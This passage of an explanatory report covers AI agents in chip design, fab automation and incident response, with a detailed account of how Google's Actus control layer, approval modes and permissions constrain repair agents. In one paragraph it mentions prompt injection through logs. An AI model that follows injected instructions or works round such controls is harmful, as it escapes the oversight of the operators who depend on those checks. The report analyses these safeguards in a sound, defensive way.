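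The largest suppliers are moving in the same direction. Nvidia trains specialised models on its own RTL and documentation, though it distinguishes this from autonomous chip design. *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* (Downing, 2026) describes seven specialised agents that work alongside customers' own models and agents. Synopsys planned general availability by the end of 2026, so independent results from customers are not yet available.

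### Why verification limits autonomy

A software company can often fix a bug by releasing a new version the same day, but a chip company has to pay for a new set of masks, the stencils for printing circuits, and wait months for new chips. Krishna and colleagues put one mask set for the newest 2 nm processes at over $30 million and cite estimates that verification takes more than half of a chip's development budget.

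Even small circuits can have too many possible inputs to test them all. A unit that adds two 32-bit numbers has 2<sup>64</sup> possible pairs of inputs, about 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup>, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years. Design Conductor tested its own adder with 918,000 cases, some random and some chosen because they often cause errors. Confidence in those tests depends on the choice of cases and on the reference that supplies the right answers.

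For the adder and for VerCore, people had built the reference independently. When an agent writes both a circuit and its tests without such a reference, it can misread the specification the same way in both, and every test will pass. VerTQ was less clear. It mixed number formats to save space, so its answers differed slightly from those of the reference software, and each difference could have been harmless rounding or a bug. Design Conductor traced the differences to their causes and attributed most of them to reasonable trade-offs. It also found a real error in a unit that calculates exponentials. An engineer checking those judgements would have to repeat much of the work.

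A mathematical proof can cover every input. Hardwareluxx reports that Architect Labs produced more than 800,000 lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof, to verify Frostbite's 31 hardware blocks. Engineers don't need to read the proofs, but they still need to read the statements being proved, because a design can be proved to match a specification that is wrong. Outsiders can't yet examine Frostbite's specification or RTL, though the company says it will release the RTL.

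People still make the decision at sign-off. Until then, an agent can work at roughly L3 on Google's autonomy scale, because it acts on files that engineers can discard. Sending the layout to a factory commits the company to an expense it can't recover. Before that, staff can reject an agent's design as easily as one of AlphaChip's layouts, provided they notice the fault.

After tape-out, staff can turn off a faulty feature only if the designers gave it a switch. Settings that software can adjust after manufacture could leave more room for correction. One of ArchAgent's policies had 13 of them, including thresholds and bonuses, and tuning them for each program gained a further 1.5% in simulation. Adjusting them would also let staff correct a bad value without new masks, but not a fault in the fixed circuits.

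### Can engineers still check the work?

Igor Markov, the critic of AlphaChip, is optimistic about AI in some parts of chip design. He told Tom's Hardware that AI can turn an engineer's written description of a chip's power wiring into the formal version that software needs in a couple of hours instead of days, although someone still has to check it. He is most hopeful about agents that manage the design process, for instance by recognising early that a run will fail and restarting it. But he doubts that success on a few examples shows that a method works in general. He also warns that engineers who ask for the best chip without formally defining "best" will "play whack-a-mole" with the results. This is consistent with the evidence from Verkor, where Design Conductor sometimes produced a much slower processor when the specification didn't limit the average number of clock cycles per instruction.

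Sagar Karandikar and Borivoje Nikolić, two of the Berkeley researchers behind ArchAgent, see more potential for new ideas. Nikolić thinks AI may be less inclined than people to assume that an old circuit arrangement is still close to the best when a design moves to a new manufacturing process. Karandikar calls ArchAgent a "first sign of life" for language models that design new logic, but says there is "still a lot of human guidance". In the paper, they and their colleagues call checking and explaining machine-generated policies a key bottleneck, and suggest automating part of this work too.

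Krishna and colleagues write that human review is also the main bottleneck for Verkor's Design Conductor 2.0, and that the only remedy they have found is for designers to think through the main constraints before the agent starts. In *Architecture 2.0*, Reddi expects architects to spend more of their time deciding what a design is for, what counts as evidence, and whether to reject the design.

In these accounts, people work at the beginning and end of the process and spend less time on what happens in between. Krishna and colleagues predict that a team of 100 or more, which now works on one chip, will explore many designs at once and tape out even the most complex chips in 3 to 6 months. Suppose 100 engineers now spend 27 months on a chip, and in future ten groups of ten each finish one in four and a half months. Human effort per chip would fall from 2,700 person-months to 45. Verification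 now takes more than half of the spending, so a group that small couldn't repeat today's checks by hand. Its members could still refuse to sign off, but they would rely mostly on tests that the agents wrote and ran.

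## Automation inside chip factories

Once engineers release a layout for manufacture, it goes to a fab, where software moves the wafers, chooses the machine for each step and adjusts the machines between wafers. Most of this software is decades old and follows rules that engineers wrote. Chipmakers now want AI agents and robots to do some of the work that still needs people, but most of these plans are at the trial stage or earlier.

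### A wafer's route

A wafer is a disc of silicon, 30 cm across in modern fabs, on which the factory builds many chips at once. Over two or three months it goes through thousands of steps. Machines, which fabs call tools, coat it with a thin film, print a pattern, etch away material, clean the surface and measure the result, then do much the same for the next layer. Up to 25 wafers travel together as a lot in a sealed plastic pod. A typical step goes like this:

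1. The manufacturing execution system (MES), the fab's central record, looks up the lot's next step and the tools that engineers have approved for it.
2. When one of those tools is nearly free, a dispatching program picks a lot from those waiting.
3. A vehicle on a ceiling rail collects the pod, carries it across the fab and lowers it onto the tool.
4. The tool loads its recipe, a list of settings such as gas flow, temperature and time. Run-to-run control may first change one or two of them.
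5. While the tool works, fault detection software checks its sensor readings and can stop it.
6. A measuring tool checks some of the wafers, and run-to-run control uses the results to adjust the recipe for later ones.

A common dispatching rule divides the time until a lot is due by the processing time it still needs, and the lot with the lowest score goes first. A lot due in ten days with eight days of work left scores 1.25. One due in six days with six days of work left scores 1.0, so it runs before the other. Time limits between steps can change that order. After some cleaning steps, for example, a wafer must enter the next tool within hours, before its surface oxidises.

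| System | Fixed or learned | In use since roughly |
|---|---|---|
| MES | Fixed rules | 1980s |
| Dispatching | Mostly fixed rules | 1980s |
| Overhead transport | Mostly fixed rules | 2000, with 30 cm wafers |
| Run-to-run control | A fixed formula that updates a few numbers from data | 1990s |
| Fault detection | Fixed limits, increasingly with learned models | 1990s |
| Virtual metrology (predicting a measurement instead of taking it) | Learned | 2000s |

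Hutcheson (2025), in *AI in the Semiconductor Industry*, mentions efforts to use AI in fabs from the late 1970s and lists lithography, scheduling and the early detection of tool failures among its first uses. He credits AMD with the first fab-wide system, in Austin, where in the 1990s and early 2000s feedback loops between tools adjusted later steps. AMD's head of manufacturing kept computers out of another fab, which Hutcheson calls a perfect A/B test. He says AMD soon closed its Silicon Valley production fabs because Austin was producing more than all of them together. But fabs can differ in age, equipment and products, so the comparison doesn't show how much the software contributed. Hutcheson calls these systems "agentic", but they did not use language models.

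### Adjusting the recipe between wafers

Tools drift. Residue builds up on the walls of an etching chamber and parts wear down, so the same recipe slowly gives a different result. Run-to-run control corrects for this. Suppose an etching tool follows the formula

$$\text{depth} = 2t + d$$

where depth is in nanometers, $t$ is the etching time in seconds, and $d$ is the drift. The target is 100 nm. The controller starts by assuming no drift, so it sets 50 seconds.

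The first wafer measures 104 nm, which suggests a drift of 4 nm. The controller doesn't fully trust a single reading, so it blends the new figure with its old estimate:

$$\hat{d}_{\text{new}} = w\,(\text{measured depth} - 2t) + (1 - w)\,\hat{d}_{\text{old}}$$

With a weight $w$ of 0.4, the new estimate is 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 0 = 1.6 nm. The next etching time is (100 − 1.6) / 2 = 49.2 seconds. If the true drift stays at 4 nm, the following wafers come out like this:

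| Wafer | Etching time | Depth | New drift estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 s | 104 nm | 1.6 nm |
| 2 | 49.2 s | 102.4 nm | 2.56 nm |
| 3 | 48.72 s | 101.44 nm | 3.14 nm |
| 4 | 48.43 s | 100.86 nm | 3.48 nm |

The error shrinks by 40% with each wafer. A weight of 1 would have removed it at once, but it would also have reacted fully to a bad measurement. If the tool had not drifted and the 104 nm reading was a measuring error, a weight of 1 would make the next wafer 4 nm too shallow, while a weight of 0.4 would make it 1.6 nm too shallow. But a low weight is slower to follow a drift that keeps growing. If the drift rises by 0.2 nm per wafer, this controller settles at 0.5 nm too deep unless engineers add a second estimate for the rate of change.

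Engineers also limit how much the controller can adjust the process. If it calculates a time below 45 seconds, for example, the tool probably has a fault, and the software should alert an engineer instead of continuing to compensate.

### Predicting a measurement instead of taking it

Measuring takes time, so fabs measure only some wafers and often get the results late. If the first reading in the example arrived after five more wafers had gone through at 50 seconds, all five would be etched 4 nm too deep. Virtual metrology shortens the wait by using a model to predict the etch depth of every wafer from the tool's sensor readings, such as gas pressure and temperature. The run-to-run controller then uses the prediction.

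The danger is a consistent error in the model. If the model predicts depths 2 nm too high, the controller will shorten the etch until the predicted depth is 100 nm, while the real depth is 98 nm. The process will appear to be on target, and only a real measurement can reveal the mistake. Past production data may also be of little use for training the model, as with the logs from Google's cooling controllers, because run-to-run control has kept the results close to the target.

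SK hynix, the Korean memory chip maker, uses AI in research and development to decide which measurements to take. Dong-Ilbo's *‘AI 공장장’이 반도체 설계-제조 총괄… 숙련공 노하우도 익힌다* (2026) reports that this raised measuring throughput 30-fold and improved yield, the share of chips that work. The article doesn't say how much yield improved, or how often the company checks the measurements the AI skips.

Older fault detection systems sampled one sensor at a time and compared it with a fixed limit. At a workshop held by SEMI, the chip equipment industry's trade association, one speaker described software that learns how a tool's sensor readings normally change during a step and how much they usually vary. It can then flag a wafer whose readings follow an unusual path, even if they all stay within their limits. SEMI also reports that classifying defects with AI cut the search for a cause from days to hours, and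 it reports a 0.3% gain in working chips. These figures come from speakers at an industry event, and SEMI's summary doesn't identify the factories.

### Lithography and scheduling in production

Light spreads as it passes through a mask, so corners print rounded and fine lines blur. Software compensates by distorting the mask. It simulates how the pattern will print, compares the result with the intended shapes, moves the edges and simulates again, for billions of shapes. NVIDIA estimates that a typical set of masks takes at least 30 million hours of processor time. With 10,000 processors running continuously, 30 million hours of work would take about four months.

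NVIDIA (2024) announced that TSMC was going into production with NVIDIA's cuLitho software, which NVIDIA said accelerated computational lithography 40 to 60 times. *NVIDIA and TSMC Bring AI Into Fabs to Advance Semiconductor Design*, a June 2026 release copied by Design & Reuse, gives a much smaller figure for TSMC, a 20 to 50% improvement in "cost effectiveness or cycle time" over ordinary processors.

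Both could be accurate if they measure different things. Making half of a job 40 times faster cuts the total time by 49%, while making a fifth of it 40 times faster cuts the total by about 20%. Graphics processors also cost more than ordinary ones, which reduces any saving in money. cuLitho's production gain seems to come mainly from running physics calculations on faster chips. In 2024 NVIDIA said the platform would make generative AI for lithography possible. Engineers can simulate a corrected mask and reject it before anyone makes it, as they can with a chip layout.

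Scheduling plans further ahead than dispatching. Suppose a furnace holds four lots and runs for six hours. Three lots are waiting, and a fourth will arrive in 20 minutes. A simple dispatching rule starts the furnace now, and the fourth lot waits 5 hours 40 minutes for the next run. A scheduler would wait 20 minutes and run all four lots together. Finding good plans for thousands of lots and hundreds of tools takes a lot of computing, and the best plan changes whenever a tool breaks down.

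NVIDIA (2026) says TSMC uses NVIDIA processors to optimise fab operations. It credits faster scheduling with "notable improvements in fab productivity" and machine learning in process control with a significant reduction in variation, but the companies give no figures for either claim. The release describes faster scheduling calculations, which need not involve learning. Speakers at SEMI's workshop did describe using reinforcement learning to train software that routes wafers for better yield, shorter production times and fewer missed time limits, but SEMI reports no measured gain from a working fab. For now, the evidence for learned scheduling comes from simulations and company statements.

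### What SK hynix, Samsung and TSMC have announced

| Company | Already in use | On trial or in development | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK hynix | AI for process optimisation, maintenance and defect analysis | Agents on packaging and test lines; a system that recommends responses to line problems | Autonomous fab by 2030 |
| Samsung | A platform that shares process data with suppliers | Robots for equipment maintenance | "AI-driven factories" by 2030 |
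| TSMC | Faster lithography and scheduling software; AI in process control and defect inspection | A central platform to manage robots; a digital twin called FabTwin | Robots for cleanroom work, with no date given |

**SK hynix** has the most specific plans. Its head of digital transformation, Doh Seung-yong, told a conference in March 2026 that demand for AI chips was growing faster than the company could build fabs. Because new fabs take a long time, he said, the company must also "improve productivity in existing fabs" (The Korea Times, 2026). He wants AI to take over some of the judgement of engineers. According to 김 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 “엔비디아와 자율형 팹 구축”*, the company says this has already halved the time needed for maintenance and defect analysis. The report doesn't explain which tasks that figure covers or what the company compared them with.

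The current trial is narrower than the goal. TrendForce's *AI Agents Enter Chipmaking*, citing the Korean outlet The Elec, reports that SK hynix is introducing AI agents in stages on its back-end lines in Cheongju, which cut finished wafers into chips, then package and test them. The company is evaluating the equipment and the agents' reliability, and expects to finish by the end of 2026. It hasn't disclosed which equipment the trial involves.

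SK hynix has also reportedly tied the performance targets of the staff who approve equipment to the successful validation and deployment of AI software. These staff are best placed to report that an agent doesn't work, but the target gives them a reason not to. Targets for finding faults during the trial would weaken that incentive.

Even SK hynix's newer plans leave some decisions to people. At a company forum in September, it described a system that finds problems on production lines, analyses their causes and recommends a response. Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix bets on 3-D stacking as next frontier in AI memory* (2026) reports that employees will make the final decision. That would be L1 or L2 on Google's autonomy scale, depending on who carries out the response. 황's *SK하이닉스, 사내 챗GPT 도입 시험⋯반도체 업무 AI 활용 확대 검토* (2026) reports that in November the company was testing ChatGPT for writing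 business software but had not decided whether to allow outside AI in production.

The dates given for SK hynix's first autonomous fab don't quite agree either. In February, Dong-A Ilbo described the company's Yongin fab, due to open in 2027, as its first fully autonomous one, run entirely by AI. The same article says the company's existing fabs use AI for little more than optimising processes. A month later, Doh gave 2030 as the date for an autonomous fab. The company may mean that the Yongin fab will open in 2027 and become autonomous gradually.

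**Samsung** also has a 2030 goal, but it covers all of the company's manufacturing, including phones and televisions (Samsung, 2026). The plan involves digital twins and specialised agents for quality, production and logistics. In its chip business, TechNews' *不再讓工會罷工掐脖子，三星攜手夥伴發展無人晶圓廠架構* (2026) reports that Samsung has built a platform for sharing process data with its equipment and parts suppliers in real time, to prepare for an unmanned fab. The headline presents the project as a way to stop union strikes from disrupting production. TrendForce adds that Samsung now requires suppliers to include AI agents in newly ordered equipment.

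Samsung's chip division set up a permanent team on 1 September 2026 to develop robots for its plants. The robots' first job will probably be equipment maintenance. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung forms team dedicated to developing robots for chip plants* (2026) reports that the team was still working out where the robots would travel and how to store parts for them. In late November, Exame's *Não é só o smartphone* (2026) found no published information on how long each job takes the robots or how often a person has to step in.

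**TSMC** has been more cautious in public. Its chief information officer said on 1 September that the company mainly uses AI built for particular tasks. The tasks listed in UDN's *台積電打造中央機器人管理平台* are controlling process water, finding the causes of yield problems and repairing errors in mask drawings. He said robots could replace machine parts and refill consumables once TSMC has a central platform for managing robots and has adapted the cleanroom and its packaging to suit them.

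### What "lights-out" leaves to people

A "lights-out" fab is fully automated and runs 24 hours a day (DIGITIMES, *The 'Lights-Out' Factory*, 2025). Nobody works on the factory floor, so it needs no lights. SEMI says lights-out operation is moving from an aspiration to an engineering roadmap. The term describes staffing on the floor, which reveals little about who makes the decisions. Engineers in an office could still approve every recipe in a lights-out fab, and software could make most decisions in a fab full of technicians.

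Maintenance is the biggest obstacle to running a chip factory with nobody on the floor. Plasma wears away the inside of an etching chamber, so technicians open it, replace parts, clean it and then run test wafers before production resumes. At Samsung, contractors and engineers do this work, and the parts and procedures differ from one machine to the next, so the company has to standardise the work before a robot can do it. The equipment maker Lam Research launched a robot in 2024 for repetitive jobs such as installing and cleaning consumable parts. Planned maintenance suits robots best because people can prepare the parts and the procedure beforehand. But SEMI reports that factory managers spend 40 to 70% of their time on unexpected equipment failures, and unplanned downtime can cost up to $1 million an hour.

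New processes also need people, because a learned model has little data to start from. A team leader at SK hynix explained that chipmakers bring in new equipment and materials for new products every year, so they have less time than other industries to make models accurate. *SK하이닉스, 반도체 공정 분석 30배 가속한 비결은 엔비디아 AI* (박, 2026) describes how the company addresses this in etching, with a model that imitates a physical simulation and predicts the shape each recipe will produce. Engineers can try many recipes on the model and then make fewer real wafers. People still have to make those wafers and decide whether to trust the model when its predictions don't match the results.

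Yield problems are hard to diagnose from past data when possible causes occur together. Suppose every bad wafer in a week went through etching tool 7 and was processed with the same batch of chemicals. An engineer can't tell from those records whether the tool or the chemicals caused the defects, but can test this by splitting a new lot between tools 7 and 8 and using the same chemicals in both. SEMI's workshop similarly concluded that purely statistical AI is unreliable for finding root causes and that fabs need models of cause and effect.

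When a lot may be faulty, someone has to decide whether to continue, hold it or scrap it. Suppose a lot would sell for $400,000 if it turned out well, and finishing it would cost another $100,000. Continuing makes sense only if the chance of a good result is above 25%, or higher if the lot would take tool time from healthy ones. Engineers can hold the lot and measure more wafers to improve that estimate, but if they hold it too long, they may miss the time limit for starting the next step.

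An official at SK AX, the IT company of SK hynix's parent group, told Dong-A Ilbo that in identical situations experts sometimes stop production and sometimes only watch. SK AX is recording those decisions alongside sensor data and alarm histories so that an AI agent can learn from them before the experts retire. The group has applied the system at its energy, chemical, shipbuilding and battery companies, where it is still being validated. The recorded decisions will help the agent only if the sensors also captured what the expert noticed. If an expert held back a batch of wafers because a pump sounded wrong, the record may show different decisions for the same readings.

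### Stopping a tool or a lot

Engineers can intervene at several levels:

- **The tool.** Safety circuits inside it cut gas or power if they detect a danger such as a leak, whatever the factory software is doing. Staff can also switch a tool to local control, so that it takes commands from its own panel and ignores the fab's central system.
- **The queue.** An engineer can mark a tool as unavailable in the MES. The dispatcher then sends lots to other approved tools.
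- **The lot.** An engineer can put a lot on hold in the MES, and its pod stays on a shelf until someone releases it.
- **The controller.** An engineer can turn off run-to-run control, and the tool then repeats a fixed recipe.

Switching off a controller needs some care, because the original settings may no longer work. In the etching example, the controller eventually settles at 48 seconds, which gives a depth of 100 nm despite the drift. If an engineer switches it off and restores the original 50-second recipe, the next wafer will be etched to 104 nm again. Keeping the 48-second setting gives the right depth until the drift changes, so staff have some time to measure wafers and adjust the recipe themselves. The same problem arises with cooling controllers when a plant's conditions have changed since its old rules were set.

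In an ordinary case, staff can meet all four conditions for an override. Measurements show the fault, the MES gives them access, a held lot can often wait for hours, and other tools can do the work. The last condition fails if only one tool in the fab can do the step, because lots then queue until that tool is back in service.

AI built into chipmaking machines could be harder for staff to turn off. Speakers at SEMI's workshop argued that fabs need models that run on the machines themselves, because sending data to the cloud is too slow and raises security concerns. Disconnecting such a machine from the network would not stop its model, so staff would need a separate switch for the model on the machine. If every supplier adds its own agent, as Samsung is asking, technicians may have to learn a different switch for each make of machine.

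### Why a fab can't go back to carrying pods by hand

Staff can stop the transport system, but they couldn't move enough pods by hand to keep the fab at full output. A fab that starts 50,000 wafers a month starts 2,000 lots. If each lot needs 1,000 moves between tools, the fab makes 2 million moves a month, or about 2,800 an hour. A person who takes ten minutes to find, carry and load a pod makes six moves an hour, so the fab would need more than 460 people carrying pods at all times, or about 1,850 across four crews. With a hundred carriers, it would run at roughly a fifth of its normal output.

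The carriers would also not know what to carry without the MES. With a production time of three months, the fab would hold about 6,000 pods that look alike, at different points in their routes. If the MES records were unavailable, staff would have to stop moving pods, because sending a lot to the wrong tool could ruin it.

In August 2018, a computer virus caused a large loss of automation at TSMC's fabs in Taiwan. TSMC (2018) reported that a mistake during software installation on a new tool let the virus spread once staff connected the tool to the network. The outbreak began on the evening of 3 August and affected computers and fab tools to a different degree in each fab. By 2 p.m. on 5 August, staff had recovered about 80% of the affected tools, and TSMC expected to recover the rest the next day. The company did not mention running the tools by hand.

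TSMC first estimated that the outbreak would cost about 3% of its third-quarter revenue. For comparison, a complete three-day stop in a 92-day quarter would reduce its output by 3.3%. In October, TSMC (2018) lowered the estimate to about 2%, or $170 million of its $8.49 billion in revenue, and said it had made up about 75% of the affected shipments within the quarter. It's unclear whether the 2% includes the shipments that TSMC made up.

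TSMC recovered in 2018 by stopping, cleaning its tools and catching up later. This works for a few days because a fab, unlike a rack of running AI chips, can stop safely. Wafers in sealed pods can generally wait, though those inside a tool or close to a time limit may be lost.

The virus involved no AI, but it matters for plans to put agents in fab tools because it spread from a new machine to the rest of the fab through the network. Fabs can't protect their machines the way offices protect computers. SEMI explains that a security patch that is harmless in an office can change a tool's timing or the stability of its process, so engineers have to test each patch before installing it. Agents from many suppliers would add more software to keep secure, on machines that may run for many years. If an agent were faulty or infected, the fab would need its tool to work without it, and Samsung could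 require suppliers to demonstrate that before it accepts each machine.

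## Agents that diagnose and repair production systems

When an online service goes down, the engineer on call tries to end the harm to users within minutes. Several companies now give part of that job to language-model agents, and Google has published a detailed account of how its system handles an alert.

### One alert at Google

If a new release of a payment service started rejecting one payment in ten in a single region, an alert would usually fire because the error rate had crossed a fixed threshold. Malesevic and Heiser write that Google also uses models to detect unusual behaviour in services whose customers' needs vary too much for a single threshold. Another tool, Detectr, looks for outages in complaints from support tickets, forums and social media. It removes irrelevant posts, groups the rest and writes a report on each likely outage. These reports can reveal failures that don't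 show up in the service's own measurements.

Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe a system called AI Alert that intercepts the alert before it reaches anyone. It has only about two minutes to investigate, since payments keep failing while it works. It runs many queries in parallel on monitoring data, logs, records of recent changes and maps of service dependencies. It can read all this but can't change anything. It attaches its findings to the alert, with links to the original data so that an engineer can check them. In this case it might add that the new release reached the region four minutes before the errors began.

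When someone declares an incident, another system searches playbooks (written instructions for known faults), logs and records of similar incidents, then offers the engineer one likely cause and steps to verify it. Here the engineer could compare machines running the old release with machines running the new one. Engineers can also open an investigation dashboard that software assembles for that incident. Google's product teams have contributed over a hundred "troubleshooters" to these dashboards, each checking for particular symptoms.

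With these tools a person still makes the repair, which is L1 on Google's autonomy scale. AI Operator, Google's first-responder agent for alerts, can make repairs itself. It runs several investigations at once, guided by examples of how experts handled similar incidents, and can start sub-agents to examine logs or related services more closely. Once it has settled on a cause, it chooses a mitigation, such as moving the region's traffic elsewhere or going back to the previous release. It needs an engineer's approval for critical operations (L2) but not for minor incidents (L3).

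AI Operator sends its chosen action to the control layer between Google's agents and its production systems, and that layer checks the action and carries it out. AI Operator then waits for a set period. If the alert hasn't cleared, it investigates again and forms a new plan. If it can't find the cause or the situation falls outside its limits, it hands the incident to an engineer and posts its whole investigation in the incident tool so that the engineer doesn't have to start over. Engineers can also read its reasoning while it works, comment on a step, or tell it to look elsewhere.

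### Why the agent doesn't carry out its own repairs

Papapanagiotou and colleagues call the control layer Actus in some places and the Actuation Agent in others. Despite the second name, its safety checks are fixed and give the same answer each time for the same conditions. Actus shows AI Operator a list of the actions currently available, such as draining traffic or adding capacity. AI Operator requests one, and Actus turns the request into an exact plan. Before it runs the plan, Actus makes several checks:

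- It does a dry run, which predicts the effect of the action without changing anything.
- It confirms that the action concerns an open incident.
- It looks for other actions in progress that might conflict.
- It assesses the risk, which can depend on releases under way, other incidents and the time of day.

If the risk is high, Actus downgrades the request from L3 to L2, as described earlier.

Every request should go through one service because actions that are safe individually can overload a system when combined. Suppose four groups of machines, which Google calls cells, can each handle 100 units of traffic and currently handle 70. If an agent drains one cell, the other three can absorb its traffic, carrying about 93 units each. But if a second agent, working on a different alert, drains another cell at the same time, the remaining two cells receive 280 units with a total capacity of 200.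 Actus can refuse the second request because it also received the first.

Separation also limits what an agent can do if it goes wrong. Google gives each agent its own identity and grants permissions only when a task needs them, because an agent with an engineer's full access could take down global systems after one mistaken prompt. Papapanagiotou and colleagues also list the risk of prompt injection, in which text an agent reads contains instructions meant to manipulate it. Logs are an obvious route because they often contain text that outsiders typed. Even a manipulated agent could request only the listed actions, and Actus would check each one. Google can also replace the language model behind an agent without rewriting the checks, though it would need to test the new model's proposals.

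These checks are better at stopping dangerous repairs than useless ones. If AI Operator wrongly identifies a healthy cell as the cause and the other cells have room for its traffic, draining it passes every check and payments keep failing. Because production looks most abnormal during large outages, the risk downgrade also means Actus will send engineers the most approval requests when they have the least time to read them.

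Staff can stop the agents altogether with Actus's "Red Button" controls, described earlier. Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't explain what happens to an action that staff pause partway, such as a release that Actus has undone on 40 of 100 machines.

### What Google has measured

| Tool | Reported result | How Google measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Incident hypotheses | 10% less time to mitigate, on average | A/B test |
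| Investigation dashboards | About 44% less time to mitigate, for supported incidents | Not stated |
| Anomaly detection in the dashboards | 195% more findings | Not stated |
| Detectr | Hundreds of hours less customer impact in total | Not stated |
| AI Operator | Runs on thousands of incidents | No success rate given |

The 10% reduction in average mitigation time is the most reliable figure because it comes from an A/B test. Some incidents got the new tool's hypotheses and others didn't, so a quiet month or a better-trained team can't easily explain the difference. Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't give the number of incidents or a margin of error.

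The dashboards would cut the same 50 minutes to 28, but they aren't necessarily four times as useful as the hypotheses. The 44% reduction covers only supported incidents, presumably those a team has built troubleshooters for. Teams probably build these for faults they know well and can fix quickly anyway. If Google compared supported incidents with all the others, some of the 44% would come from the supported faults being easier to fix. The 195% rise in findings is even harder to interpret, because it doesn't measure how many of the extra findings were relevant.

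Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't report how many incidents AI Operator repaired, how often it escalated or whether any repair made things worse. They show one run in which it misdiagnosed the cause and failed to end the incident. A language model then criticised the agent's reasoning and filed a bug report with a plan for improving it.

Google appears to have the data to calculate a success rate for its agents, because it tests them every night on recent real incidents. A language model grades the investigation. Ordinary code grades the repair, and accepts it only if it exactly matches the reference answer, including which program and version to restore. Google sorts its reference answers into bronze (labelled automatically), silver (labelled by a program that Google has calibrated against expert answers) and gold (verified by experts).

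Errors in the reference answers distort an agent's score. If an agent chooses the right repair in 95 of 100 incidents but 10 of the 100 reference answers are wrong, it would score only about 86%. Google has experts review a varied sample of incidents to estimate this gap. But for some reference answers, software suggests what the repair was, and the engineer on call accepts, edits or rejects the suggestion. A tired engineer could accept one that is slightly wrong, and the error would then be recorded as a verified answer.

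The two measures that matter for the move to L3 are precision, the share of the agent's repairs that are correct, and recall, the share of all incidents that it repairs correctly. An agent that acts on 40 of 100 incidents and repairs 38 correctly has a precision of 95% and a recall of 38%. Google prioritizes precision, which makes sense because the agent can pass the remaining 60 incidents to people.

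Proving high precision takes a lot of incidents. If an agent has made $n$ repairs without a mistake, the highest failure rate $p$ that is still plausible, at the usual 95% confidence level, satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Three hundred repairs without a failure would show only that the failure rate is probably below 1%. Google grants L3 for particular scenarios, so each kind of repair needs its own record. Thousands of incidents may provide enough evidence for common repairs, like restarting a stuck task, but rare repairs will take much longer to qualify.

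### NVIDIA's agent for its own GPU clusters

NVIDIA (2026) described in November how it uses agents to run its own clusters of AI chips. When a training job slows down, the cause may be a chip, a network link or the scheduling software that assigns work to machines. Engineers often have to compare several dashboards to find the cause. NVIDIA's AI Factory Operations Agent lets them ask questions in a chat window instead. A central agent passes each question to specialised agents for areas such as hardware, job recovery and monitoring data. These agents reach the cluster through approved tools and run in a sandbox that restricts what they can access.

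According to the machine-generated summary on NVIDIA's post, read-only investigation helps build engineers' trust, as does reasoning they can review before acting. A diagram in the same post shows the agents also running commands to resolve issues. If both are accurate, the system works mostly at L1, but some agents can go further.

The agent uses NVIDIA's Nemotron models, which run on NVIDIA's machines. The models, chat window and tools run as services under Kubernetes, software that starts and restarts programs across many computers. If those services share a cluster with the jobs they diagnose, a serious Kubernetes failure could also disable the agent.

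Part of NVIDIA's Mission Control, the software that also responds to coolant leaks, uses AI models and fixed rules to detect failures. NVIDIA says it restarts a failed training job from its last good checkpoint without manual intervention. Suppose a job on 1,000 chips saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes. On average, a restart loses 15 minutes of work, or 250 chip-hours. If the job waited 20 minutes for an engineer to approve the restart, the idle chips would waste another 333 chip-hours, more than the restart itself. A single restart also loses at most 30 minutes of work, a small loss that is known in advance.

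The software still has to find the faulty machine and remove it from the job, or the job could fail again in the same place. NVIDIA says Mission Control links faults to particular hardware behaviour and isolates them.

### What commercial agents do by default

Microsoft, Amazon and the monitoring company Datadog sell agents for other companies' systems. The agents all investigate without asking permission, but they differ in what they can change.

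| Product | What it does without asking | What needs a person |
|---|---|---|
| Azure SRE Agent (Microsoft) | Investigates, and also makes changes under any response plan set to Autonomous | Changes to Azure resources in Review mode |
| AWS DevOps Agent (Amazon) | Investigates and writes a repair plan | Every change, after the customer has enabled changes |
| Bits AI SRE (Datadog), at launch | Investigates alerts and posts its findings | Merging a code fix or choosing a suggested action |

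According to Microsoft's *Run Modes*, a new agent starts in Review mode, where it proposes actions for an administrator to approve or refuse. For example, it might propose restarting a slow web service and warn of 30 to 60 seconds of downtime. But incident response plans default to Autonomous, and the agent's own mode applies only to plans without a setting. A customer could apparently choose Review, add a response plan without changing its default, and end up with an agent that repairs production without approval. Microsoft recommends Review for production incidents, so customers who follow its advice have to change the plans' default.

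This is looser than what Microsoft described in an October 2025 update, which said that by default the agent never changed Azure resources without explicit human approval. Review mode covers only operations on Azure infrastructure, so the agent can send emails, post messages and query outside data without approval unless the customer adds separate rules.

Permissions are a second control. According to Microsoft's Learn page *Run modes*, an agent without the necessary permission has to ask a user for temporary access, even in Autonomous mode. A cautious customer can therefore grant few permissions. With enough permissions, the agent can run any command in Azure's command-line tool. Microsoft's examples include the command that assigns roles, which changes what people and programs can access.

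Microsoft suggests using Review mode for two to four weeks, then switching to Autonomous mode for the kinds of repair that staff always approve. That may be too short for uncommon faults. By the formula above, ten good repairs in a row are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 26%.

Amazon Web Services' (AWS) agent could only investigate until August 2026, when AWS added the ability to make changes. The customer must first give the agent a special role and switch the feature on, and an operator must then approve every change (Takayama, 2026, *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)*).

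The agent's role can have very broad permissions. AWS's standard policy for it, *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* (2026), allows everything except most operations in nine services that deal with accounts, identity and access. But when the operator approves a change, AWS issues temporary credentials that work only for the approved operation and resources, and the operation must be on a list that AWS maintains. Even with the operator's approval, the agent will not delete resources or change the limits on its own permissions.

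Takayama tested the feature with two faults from an AWS demonstration. In one, he deleted the firewall rule that let an application reach its database. The agent wrote a repair plan but couldn't carry it out because adding a firewall rule wasn't on AWS's list of allowed actions. In the other, outgoing traffic had lost its route. Takayama approved the repair, the agent added a route, and the application recovered. The tests show that the agent can diagnose faults it isn't allowed to repair, but two staged faults are too few to show how accurate it is.

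For faults in code, AWS describes a slower route. A coding agent writes the fix and opens a pull request, which proposes the change for review. A developer approves it, and the usual release process deploys it. The fix gets the same review as any other change, but customers may have to wait for it while the fault continues.

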